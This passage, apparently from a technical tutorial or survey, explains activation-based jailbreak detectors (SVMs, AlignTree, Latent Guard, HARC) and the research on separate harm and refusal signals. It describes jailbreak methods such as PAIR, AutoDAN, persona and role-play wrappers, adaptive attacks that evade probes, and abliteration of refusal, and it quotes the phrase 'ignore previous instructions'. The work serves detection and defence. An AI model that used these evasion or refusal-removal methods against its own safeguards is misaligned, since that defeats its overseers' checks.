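Many straight lines separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones among the nine points in the table. A support vector machine (SVM) picks the line that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. The label y is now +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the SVM scales the weights so that the nearest prompts on each side score exactly +1 and −1. The width of the gap is then 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so smaller weights give a wider gap. Some textbooks call this width the margin, while others call half of it the margin.

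Real classes usually overlap, so the SVM trades the width of the gap against errors:

```
minimise  ½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))
```

The second term is the hinge loss. It is 0 for a prompt on the correct side and outside the gap, and it grows steadily as a prompt moves into the gap and onto the wrong side. A larger C penalises errors more heavily, which narrows the gap.

The line with weights (2, 1) and threshold 7.5 separates the nine toy points with the widest gap. Three harmful prompts, at (4, 1), (2.5, 4) and (2, 5), score 9 and lie on one edge of the gap. The harmless role-play prompt scores 6 and lies on the other edge. The gap is 3/√5 wide, or about 1.34. The points on its edges are called "support vectors". Deleting the harmful prompt at (6, 0), which lies well outside the gap, would not move the boundary.

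Logistic regression and a linear SVM both produce a weighted sum and a straight boundary, so the SVM can't represent anything that logistic regression can't. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), which compares both classifiers with the difference in means on another task, notes that they differ only in their training objective. In logistic regression, every prompt has some influence because the cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly 0. An SVM's boundary depends instead on the hardest cases, such as harmless role play and disguised attacks, so a wrong label on one of those can do more damage than a wrong label on an obvious case.

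### A support vector machine with a curved boundary

For some arrangements of activations, no straight boundary separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Suppose a harmless question about computer security has the activation (3.25, 2.5), halfway between the harmful prompts at (4, 1) and (2.5, 4). A linear score at the midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so if both harmful prompts score above the threshold, the harmless one must too.

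An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can handle this case. The kernel measures how similar two activations u and v are, and the SVM scores a new activation by its similarity to the support vectors:

```
K(u, v)  = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)
score(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b
```

K is 1 when two activations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Training sets the weights αᵢ, which are zero for every example that is not a support vector. With γ = 1, the harmless security question has a similarity of 1 to itself and only 0.06 to each of its two harmful neighbours. The SVM can therefore classify a small region around the question as harmless, inside the larger region it classifies as harmful.

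The constant γ sets how far each example's influence reaches. When γ is large, that reach is short, so the boundary can wind around individual prompts. Lowering γ makes the boundary smoother.

When a prompt is far from all the training examples, every similarity is close to 0 and the score is close to b, so the SVM makes the same decision about every such prompt, whether harmful or not. A new kind of attack, or an unfamiliar kind of harmless prompt, could be this far from the training examples. A linear score keeps changing with distance, so it still depends on the prompt, though it may be equally wrong.

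### Turning a score into a probability

The score of an SVM has no fixed scale, so a score of 1 from one SVM may mean something different from a score of 1 from another. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts the score f into an estimated probability of harm:

```
P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B))
```

The developer chooses A and B by minimising the cross-entropy loss, preferably on prompts the SVM was not trained on, because its scores on its training prompts are overconfident. If A = −2 and B = 0, scores of −1, 0 and 1 become probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88.

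As long as A is negative, the curve always rises, so Platt scaling doesn't change an SVM's ranking of prompts or its AUROC. It helps when combining several SVMs because it puts their outputs on the same scale. The probabilities reflect how common harmful prompts were in the data used to fit the curve, so they would be far too high for traffic in which attacks are rare.

### Different classifiers on the same data

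In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether the more flexible classifiers make better detectors. He trained four kinds on the same activations from each of five open models: the difference in means, logistic regression, an RBF SVM and a small neural network. The training set had 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests. Each detector's threshold was set so that 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests scored above it.

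The test set had 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. The difference-in-means classifier flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests, but also 69–99% of the legitimate ones. The other three classifiers flagged only 0–21% of the legitimate requests, but they also flagged only 20–67% of the harmful ones. Using a curved boundary did not produce a detector that was good at both catching harmful requests and passing legitimate ones.

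Better training examples helped much more. Schwarz trained logistic regression, RBF SVMs and neural networks on matched pairs from three of the models, then tested them on held-out pairs. All three reached an AUROC between 0.980 and 0.995. These classifiers also summarized the prompt differently, using the activation at the last token of the request, so the new training pairs may not account for the whole gain. But straight and curved boundaries did about equally well, which suggests that the boundary's shape was not the main obstacle.

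Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested classifiers on prompts from unfamiliar sources. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, commands hidden in documents, and ordinary text. In a standard test, which mixes the datasets and holds out some prompts from each, logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B activations had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, scored lower, at 0.841.

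That ordering is weaker evidence against flexible classifiers than it looks, because the two had similar average accuracy at a fixed threshold, 81.8% for logistic regression and 80.1% for the network. The drop between the two test designs matters more, and averages hide much of it. When the dataset being tested was held out of training, logistic regression caught 91% of AdvBench prompts but only 43% of HarmBench prompts.

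### How AlignTree combines projections and SVMs

*AlignTree*, an AAAI paper by Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), combines the refusal direction with RBF SVMs because earlier research had found refusal to be partly non-linear, so a single direction might miss some of the evidence. The detector works in four steps.

Goren and colleagues use the method of Arditi and colleagues to find a single refusal direction. They then project the final prompt token's activation at each layer onto that direction, which gives one number per layer.

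A separate RBF support vector machine (SVM) is trained for each layer at each of eight token positions, the first three tokens of the prompt and the last five. Of the resulting 8L SVMs, where L is the number of layers, the L/2 with the highest validation accuracy are kept. Platt scaling converts each SVM's score into a probability. SVMs at the first three positions can use only information from the start of the prompt.

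AlignTree classifies prompts with a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Each tree sorts prompts through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the projection at layer 12 exceeds some value. The forest has 50 trees, each at most six tests deep. For a model with L layers, its inputs are the L projections and the L/2 SVM probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, AlignTree trains 256 SVMs, keeps 16, and gives the forest 48 numbers per prompt.

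A forest can learn patterns that neither signal shows alone. If a jailbreak suppresses refusal but leaves other evidence of harm, the projection may be low while several SVM probabilities are high. A tree can test for that combination.

**Threshold.** The forest's output is a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold on it is the one that maximises this quantity on a validation set:

```
F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),   with β = 0.2
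```

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, and recall is the detection rate. A β below 1 gives precision more weight than recall. A threshold with precision 0.99 and recall 0.80 has F = 0.98, but swapping the two values gives only 0.81. The rule therefore favours thresholds that raise few false alarms, even if they miss more attacks. Precision depends on how common harmful prompts are, so the same rule could select a different threshold on a validation set that resembled real traffic.

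The refusal direction and the SVMs use harmful prompts from five collections of direct requests, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and harmless prompts from Alpaca. Only the forest's training set includes jailbreaks. It contains prompts from JailbreakBench and from two attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, along with harmless prompts from Alpaca and XSTest. PAIR rewrites prompts automatically, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.

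### Attack success with and without AlignTree

Goren and colleagues tested four sets of harmful prompts. MalwareGen contains requests for malicious code, and PromptInject contains commands such as "ignore previous instructions". Both come from Garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses. The other two sets are new samples from PAIR and AutoDAN. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, both without an added defence and with AlignTree.

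| Model | MalwareGen | PromptInject | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91 → 4 | 50 → 41 | 51 → 6 | 48 → 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 → 5 | 43 → 18 | 14 → 9 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 → 10 | 50 → 40 | 36 → 10 | 6 → 1 |

Except on PromptInject, AlignTree's gains are large for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had very little resistance of its own. AlignTree barely reduced PromptInject's success rate on Qwen or Gemma. AutoDefense, a rival method in which several language-model agents discuss each case, reduced it to 0% on Qwen and 5% on Gemma. However, AutoDefense took 344 seconds to handle 100 PromptInject prompts on Qwen, compared with 25 seconds for AlignTree.

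AlignTree caused no additional refusals in these three models on four sets of harmless questions about everyday physics, social situations and school science. It often saved time on attacks, because the model doesn't have to write an answer to a blocked prompt. Llama-3.1-8B took 87 seconds to process 100 MalwareGen prompts with AlignTree, compared with 175 seconds without it.

The longer preprint, *AlignTree* (2025), has results for nine models, and these results vary more than those for the three models above. AlignTree cut PromptInject's success rate from 58% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B, but the rate rose from 39% to 40% on Gemma-3-1B and from 54% to 55% on Gemma-3-4B. MalwareGen's success rate on Gemma-3-4B fell only from 31% to 29%. AlignTree's training sets contain no attacks like PromptInject, but this can't be the whole explanation for its failures on PromptInject, because the training sets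 were the same for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Which of AlignTree's signals did the work

Goren and colleagues retrained the forest with some inputs removed or changed. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first for MalwareGen and then for PromptInject.

| Inputs to the forest | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91 / 50 | 9 / 43 | 24 / 50 |
| One refusal direction | 89 / 52 | 5 / 44 | 21 / 54 |
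| Several refusal directions | 29 / 53 | 4 / 32 | 25 / 53 |
| RBF SVMs only | 33 / 46 | 2 / 20 | 26 / 37 |
| One refusal direction and linear SVMs | 61 / 43 | 7 / 18 | 8 / 29 |
| One refusal direction and RBF SVMs (AlignTree) | 4 / 41 | 5 / 18 | 10 / 40 |

The best evidence for combining the signals comes from MalwareGen on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The attack success rate was 89% with the refusal direction alone and 61% with linear SVMs added. It was 33% with the RBF SVMs alone and 4% with the full combination. The refusal direction evidently helped the SVMs, even though it was almost useless by itself.

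The preprint compares linear SVMs with RBF SVMs, which can draw curved boundaries, on nine models. On MalwareGen, the RBF version did better on five models, worse on three and the same on one. On PromptInject, it did better on four, worse on the three Gemma models and the same on two. On Gemma-3-12B, the linear version did better on both attacks. Curved boundaries helped the Qwen models most, so these results don't establish that jailbreak detectors generally need them.

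The simplest detector, which uses only the refusal direction, sometimes outperformed full AlignTree. On Llama-3.2-1B, it cut MalwareGen's success rate from 32% to 1%, while full AlignTree left it at 20%. *AlignTree* attributes such differences to safety training, reporting that the direction works well in the Llama models and almost fails in the less resistant Qwen models. That explanation fits Qwen2.5-0.5B but not the larger Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the refusal direction alone cut MalwareGen's success rate from 32% to 0%.

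A detector can also keep attack success low and still be useless if it refuses harmless prompts. When AlignTree used RBF SVMs as its only inputs, all four attacks on Gemma-3-4B succeeded at most 10% of the time, much less often than with full AlignTree, but this version also refused 100% of the harmless questions in all four sets. This is possibly because those questions lay far from the training examples, where an RBF SVM gives every prompt nearly the same score, though Goren and colleagues did not test this.

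Small differences in these tables mean little. If each test had 100 prompts, as the timing measurements did, the difference between 8% and 10% is two prompts. The forest's settings also affect the results. Across the 36 combinations tested in the preprint, PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 14%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 6% in the main result for the same test.

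### What AlignTree's tests leave out

PAIR and AutoDAN appear in both the forest's training data and the final tests. Goren and colleagues made sure that no prompt was in both, but prompts from the same attack program can share much of their wording and structure. Success on new PAIR and AutoDAN prompts therefore shows that the detector can recognise familiar attacks, which is easier than recognising unfamiliar ones. Fomin's experiment suggests how large that difference can be.

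MalwareGen and PromptInject are better tests of generalisation because neither was in the training data. However, MalwareGen consists of requests for malicious code, a subject that AdvBench and similar collections also cover. PromptInject is therefore the attack least like the training prompts, and AlignTree had its weakest results on it. AutoDAN never succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B even without a defence, so AlignTree could not lower its success rate on that model.

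The harmless tests are too easy. A question about which household object would hold a door open has little in common with a harmful request, so letting it through doesn't show that the detector can handle a nurse's question about overdoses or a programmer's question about malware. XSTest would have been a harder test, but Goren and colleagues used it to train the forest, not to test the finished defence. Even XSTest might not have revealed false alarms on legitimate requests. In Schwarz's experiment, the difference-in-means detectors flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, but at the same thresholds they flagged 69–99% of the legitimate requests in the matched pairs.

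The preprint adds a test against an attacker with full access to the model. The attack combines a jailbreak template with a random search for a suffix, and it never succeeded against AlignTree on the three models tested. But the test used only 39 prompts per model, and even without a defence the attack succeeded on just four or five of them. The search also looked only for prompts that would jailbreak the model and didn't have to evade AlignTree's forest.

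An attack that adapts to a probe can evade it completely. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a middle-layer probe that blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. Under an adaptive attack, all 300 prompts scored below the probe's threshold, so it blocked none of them.

### Simpler detectors for comparison

GUARD-SLM, a defence for small language models, uses one RBF SVM on the final prompt token at one layer instead of AlignTree's forest. Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) trained it on 52,000 harmless prompts, 32,490 direct harmful requests and 9,830 jailbreak prompts from nine kinds of attack. If the SVM flags a prompt, the system returns a refusal. Otherwise the model continues from the computation it has already done.

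With this defence, eight of the nine attacks on Llama-2-7B never succeeded, and the ninth succeeded 0.74% of the time. Without it, AutoDAN succeeded 100% of the time and three other attacks more than half the time, as scored by a different judge model. These results are better than AlignTree's, but the test was easier because all nine kinds of attack were in the training data and only the underlying requests were new. Mia and colleagues also don't report a separate false-positive rate, and a detector can easily block every attack if there is no limit on false alarms.

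The layer-by-layer results suggest that at layer 0, the first in the network, the SVM may be detecting jailbreak text rather than harmful requests. It identified all the prompts from eight of the nine attacks at that layer, but its accuracy on HarmBench requests without any jailbreak text was only 50–53% in the three models tested. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy on those requests rose to 92.5% at layer 10 and 99.5% at layer 16.

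If the early-layer SVM were detecting harmful intent, the bare requests should have been at least as easy to detect as the wrapped ones. The SVM more likely detected the format of the attacks, such as a familiar template or an unusual ending. A harmless prompt in the same format, like the role-play prompt in the toy example, would then cause a false alarm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* supports this reading. Its early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643.

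Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, used logistic regression to decide which layers to switch off instead of which prompts to block. They first summarised each layer's activations with 20 numbers, using tensor decomposition, a technique that finds a small set of patterns in a large array of data. A classifier for each layer then estimated the probability of a jailbreak:

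```
z = Wᵀx
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))
```

W contains the 20 patterns. Since each entry of z is a weighted sum of x, the result is still a linear probe on the activation, but it has only 20 adjustable weights and a constant. When a layer's probability exceeded 0.7, the system skipped that layer while the model wrote its answer.

The new method was tested on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed, so any protection had to come from the method itself. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts from producing harmful answers and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention component of the selected layers stopped 61 of the jailbreak prompts and left 92 of the harmless answers intact.

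Kadali and Papalexakis counted a jailbreak as blocked if the answer was harmless, but also if it was truncated, repetitive or incoherent, so these figures are not detection rates in the usual sense. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have succeeded without the intervention. The training and test prompts were different, but the jailbreaks in both came from the same online collection, which contained no optimised suffixes or automated rewriting. Most of the 22 failures were role-play prompts that repeatedly told the model to adopt a character who never refuses.

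## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse as separate signals

A jailbreak that stops a model from refusing can also lower the projection onto its refusal direction, so a detector needs some other signal. The usual candidate is evidence that the model has recognised the request as harmful. "Recognised" here means only that its activations differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests. The argument for such a detector has two premises and a conclusion:

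1. A successful jailbreak suppresses the signal that leads to refusal.
2. The model's activations still register the request as harmful.
3. Therefore, a monitor that reads the harm signal catches attacks that get past the model's refusal.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the harm signal stays strong enough to distinguish a wrapped harmful request from a harmless prompt in similar wrapping.

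### Why the refusal direction misses successful attacks

Suppose a model receives 100 attacks, refuses 60 and answers 40. A detector that tracked the refusal decision perfectly would flag only the 60 refused prompts, so it would have a 60% detection rate but prevent no harmful answers. An attacker who adjusts a prompt until the model complies also evades this detector, without needing to know it exists.

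The optimised suffix that Arditi and colleagues tested on Qwen 1.8B comes close to this case, and they traced part of how it worked. They picked the eight attention heads (parallel units within an attention component) that contributed most to the refusal direction at the final prompt token. On a plain harmful request, these heads drew mainly on the tokens of the instruction. With the suffix added, they drew on the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

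Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so a suffix can't change the activations at the instruction before it. It can only interfere with what reaches the final token. This makes the second premise plausible for suffix attacks, and Arditi and colleagues mention that Andy Zou's group had found that suffixes changed the harmfulness representation little. However, a monitor's input doesn't mark where the instruction ends and the suffix begins.

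### Different signals at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. This suggested that the refusal forms at those tokens, so they looked for separate signals of harm and refusal by comparing the last token of the instruction with the final prompt token.

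Because harm and refusal coincide on most prompts, the informative ones are harmful instructions that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues collected both kinds, without any jailbreak text. They also averaged the activations of harmful instructions that the model refused (μ_H) and of harmless ones that it answered (μ_N). A score shows which average an activation x is closer to, where cos is the cosine similarity:

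```
score(x) = cos(x, μ_H) − cos(x, μ_N)
```

At the last instruction token, the harmful instructions that the model had answered were closer to μ_H, and the harmless ones it had refused were closer to μ_N, so instructions were grouped by harmfulness. At the final prompt token the pattern reversed, and they were grouped by whether the model had answered or refused.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation for the result at the final token. The model may have answered some harmful requests because it misjudged them as harmless, in which case the final token would still represent harmfulness, but inaccurately. Observing activations can't show which explanation is right, so the researchers changed the activations.

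### Steering one signal without the other

The harmfulness direction is the difference in means at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Adding either vector made models refuse harmless instructions, so observing refusals isn't enough to distinguish the two.

To separate the two signals, the researchers designed a "reply inversion task". In the prompt, they describe a user's request, ask whether the request could cause harm, and tell the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The expected replies reverse the usual pattern, in which a model agrees to harmless requests and refuses harmful ones.

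| The user wants to make | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (vector added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (vector subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm in both cases. The refusal direction left the answer about the cake as "No" and changed the correct answer about the bomb to "No". A vector that made requests seem more harmful would have pushed both answers towards "Certainly".

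This is stronger evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction, because "No" means "harmless" in this task but is also a word models use to refuse. In a public discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that a true refusal would decline the question instead of answering it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work more shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. The task therefore shows that the vectors have different effects, but not that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same when the refusal vector was applied.

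On jailbreak prompts, the score at the final prompt token was negative overall, but the score at the last instruction token stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. This supports the second premise only for those kinds.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal. It classifies an instruction by the group its activation falls in. A prompt counts as harmful when the score above is positive at the last instruction token. In the earlier toy example, the means are (5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. An activation of (3, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the harmful mean and 0.89 with the harmless mean. The score is the difference, 0.10, so the rule flags the prompt.

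At a single layer, this rule amounts to a linear probe. If μ̂ stands for a mean scaled to length 1, the score is:

```
score(x) = x·(μ̂_H − μ̂_N) / ‖x‖
```

Dividing by the length of x can't change the sign, so the boundary is flat and passes through the origin. Latent Guard is therefore no more flexible than a threshold on the refusal direction, and differs mainly in which token it reads.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's text guard, on prompts that had jailbroken each model. On persuasion prompts for Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 17.8%. Across suffix, persuasion and template jailbreaks, Latent Guard performed about as well as Llama Guard or better. The signal it uses also stayed largely unchanged after a fine-tuning attack, which retrains a model to accept harmful instructions.

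Every jailbreak prompt in that comparison was harmful, so accuracy on them measures only the share detected, with no limit on false alarms. The researchers also included harmless instructions that the model had wrongly refused, but those are a small and unusual part of normal use. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested several detectors on harmful requests without jailbreak text, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and XSTest.

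| Detector | Reads | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | activations | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe | activations | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | text | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | text | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard (7B) | text | 0.998 | 99.6% |

Llama Guard 3 did far better here. On the hardest pairing for Latent Guard, HarmBench requests against XSTest's safe prompts, Latent Guard caught 31% of the harmful requests and Llama Guard caught 87%. The two comparisons used different prompts, so they don't contradict each other. Latent Guard did best on persuasive rewording, where Llama Guard was weak, which supports using Latent Guard alongside a text guard rather than in place of one.

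### Harm signals in models that no longer refuse

If recognising harm doesn't depend on refusing, the harm signal should survive when someone removes a model's ability to refuse. Llorente-Saguer tested this with "abliterated" models, whose edited weights can no longer write anything along the refusal direction. The edit comes from Arditi and colleagues. For every matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, it subtracts the part that lies along the unit refusal direction r̂:

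```
W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W
```

The main experiment covered four families of small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters), with a base, an instruction-tuned and an abliterated model in each. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, taking the highest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens. He first removed the final punctuation from every prompt, because punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

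The fitted directions had an average AUROC of 0.982, and each abliterated model came within 0.003 of its instruction-tuned counterpart. The base models did about as well. In these families, the signal was therefore present before the model learned to refuse and remained after abliteration removed the refusals.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the plain difference in means detected fewer harmful prompts in the abliterated model than in the instruction-tuned one in all four families. The gap ranged from 4 to 13 percentage points, and in Llama-3.2 the detection rate was 70% instead of 83%. Training can also change the signal's direction. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3, a direction taken from the base model detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for the instruction-tuned version's own direction.

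Llorente-Saguer also compared a harm direction computed across all the prompt's tokens with one computed at the final prompt token, as the refusal direction is. The average angle between them was about 73 degrees. Both vectors came from the same prompts and separated harmful from harmless requests well, differing mainly in which tokens they summarised, so the angle doesn't confirm that harm and refusal are distinct. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the measurements can't determine whether the vectors reflect two features or two views of one, so the evidence for separate concepts still comes mostly from steering. The tests also included no jailbreaks, so they support the harm signal's independence from refusal but don't show whether it survives an attack.

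### Where role play breaks the link

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tracked the harm signal in requests wrapped in role-play. They wrote four wrappers, including a military intelligence briefing and a red-team exercise. For each harmful request from AdvBench and HarmBench, they wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic and format, then put both in the same wrapper. Across four open models, the wrappers cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 41–99% to 0–10%.

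The researchers computed the difference in means between harmful and benign requests without the wrapper (r) and with it (δ). They then measured how much of the original difference remained:

```
retention = (δ·r) / (r·r)
```

If r is (4, 0) and δ is (3, 1), retention is 12/16, or 0.75. Retention is near 1 if the wrapper left the difference along the original direction mostly intact, and near 0 if the wrapper removed most of it.

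When the wrapper overturned a refusal of an AdvBench request, retention of the harm signal in the later layers was 0.75–0.80 at the request's tokens but only 0.09–0.14 at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. When the model still refused despite the wrapper, retention at those template tokens was higher, at 0.26–0.30.

Some of this pattern follows from the order of the text. The wrappers end with a task, rules and output instructions, which come after the request and so can't alter the activations at the request's tokens. Adding these closing instructions to a fictional scenario raised the share of harmful answers by 53.7 percentage points on average.

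To test causation, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference, r − δ, to the activations at the start of the assistant's turn. In the best settings the model again refused every harmful request, although the researchers had built the vector from those same requests. On separate requests, edits that reversed the effect of one part of a wrapper also restored many refusals, but they weren't selective. Reversing the scenario's effect increased refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

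A retention of 0.75–0.80 is encouraging for a detector, but it describes the distance between two averages, so individual harmful and benign prompts could still overlap. Chowdhury and colleagues also knew which tokens made up the request because they had written the wrappers. A deployed monitor would have to find those tokens or read the whole prompt.

### Attacks that also lower the harmfulness reading

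Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) raise the main objection to the second premise in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. Their data combined 352 harmful prompts with 26 types of jailbreak. Like Zhao and colleagues, they computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, using harmless rewrites that kept most of each prompt's words. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced the activations' similarity to this direction.

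In the 2024 version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, the reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. Ball and colleagues found no clear relation between how far a jailbreak lowered the reading and how often it succeeded, so lowering the reading can't be the only way jailbreaks work. A lower reading also doesn't always mean a missed attack, since it can still be higher than the reading for harmless prompts. This may reconcile these results with the high scores that Zhao and colleagues saw for some jailbreaks.

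*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the readings for successful jailbreak prompts, taken before the model wrote anything.

| Attack | Method | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now | assigns the model a persona | high | low |
| PAIR | rewrites the request | low | high |
| CodeAttack | hides the request in a coding task | low | low |

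Only the persona attack fits the assumptions behind the detector. PAIR contradicts both assumptions, since the harmfulness reading was low and the model answered despite a high refusal reading. A monitor that measured only harmfulness would probably miss PAIR, but one that also measured the refusal direction might catch it. CodeAttack prompts were close to benign ones on both measures. Other forms of indirect wording can also lower the harmfulness reading.

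Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Both signals were strong in these tokens for the persona attack and PAIR, and moderate for CodeAttack. A monitor that also runs during the answer therefore has another chance to detect the attack, but the model has already begun to comply by then. The signal in these tokens may also come from the harmful text the model is writing, so it doesn't show that the model had recognised the request as harmful.

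Using more of the activations may also improve detection, because a harm signal that is weak along one direction at one token may still be detectable elsewhere. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports that probes on intermediate layers identified harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model began its answer, even when it went on to comply. A detector that combined several layers missed half as many harmful prompts as the model's own refusals did, and it stayed above 94% accuracy under adversarial attack.

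### Training the two signals to move together

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method that tries to repair the link inside the model. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the similarity between the activation at a later template token and the refusal direction. The coupling loss is:

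```
harmful prompt:   max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)
harmless prompt:  max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)
```

Training lowers this loss by pushing both similarities above the margin m on harmful prompts and down to 0 or less on harmless ones. Chua and colleagues applied the same loss to the first 32 tokens of the answer, using directions computed at those tokens. Another loss term trained the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, and a further one kept its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

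The table gives the percentage of attacks on JailbreakBench requests that succeeded before and after training. PAP is a persuasion attack, and DeepInception uses nested fictional scenes. The last column shows how often the model refused XSTest prompts, which test for excessive refusal.

| Model | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 → 6.0 | 65.5 → 1.0 | 24.5 → 1.0 | 35.0 → 29.0 | 10.9 → 3.5 |
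| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 → 14.0 | 72.8 → 4.0 | 63.7 → 1.0 | 41.7 → 34.0 | 9.1 → 2.6 |

Ordinary refusal training on the same data gave Llama an average attack success rate of 15.7%, compared with 9.2% for HARC, and raised its XSTest refusals to 23.9%. The coupling loss probably accounts for some of the difference, but not all of it can be attributed to that loss, because the ordinary training also lacked the term that preserves harmless answers.

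Defence against CodeAttack improved least. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the attack's weak readings on both directions, which left the training with little signal to strengthen. A monitor that reads those directions also gets a weak signal from CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues also found that an attacker with access to the weights could undo HARC with about 160 harmful training examples, and they didn't test attacks designed to evade it.

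## Whether refusal is one direction, several, or not linear

A monitor that reads one harmfulness direction and one refusal direction gets only a weak signal from attacks such as CodeAttack. Researchers disagree about whether a better monitor needs more directions or a curved boundary. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "refusal is a single direction", which can mean any of these:

- Changing activations along one direction is enough to change whether the model refuses.
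- Only one direction has this effect.
- The projection onto one direction is enough to detect jailbreaks.

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can control refusal. Neither of the other claims follows from that.

### A model with two working directions

Suppose activations have two entries, and a model refuses whenever the entries add up to more than 4.

| Prompt | Activation | Sum | Response |
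|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (3, 3) | 6 | refuses |
| Harmful request, attack A | (0, 3) | 3 | answers |
| Harmful request, attack B | (3, 0) | 3 | answers |
| Ordinary harmless request | (0, 0) | 0 | answers |
| Harmless security question | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | answers |

Adding (5, 0) to the ordinary harmless request raises its sum to 5, so the model refuses. Removing the first entry from the plain harmful request lowers its sum to 3, so the model answers. The direction (1, 0) therefore passes both usual causal tests, but so does the perpendicular direction (0, 1).

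A detector that uses only the first entry gives attack A the same score as the ordinary harmless request. A threshold of 2 on the sum of the entries catches both attacks but also flags the security question. No straight boundary can separate the attacks from the question, because the question lies halfway between them. Flagging a prompt when either entry exceeds 2 classifies all five prompts correctly. The model's refusal rule is a sum of the entries, so a detector may need a nonlinear boundary even when refusal itself is linear.

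### Concept cones

In this example, every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) also controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, call such a region a concept cone. An N-dimensional cone contains every combination of N perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N with non-negative weights:

```
r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,   every λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero
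```

For every direction in a refusal cone, adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests without affecting its answers to harmless ones. Negative weights could cancel the effect, as in the toy model, where (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged.

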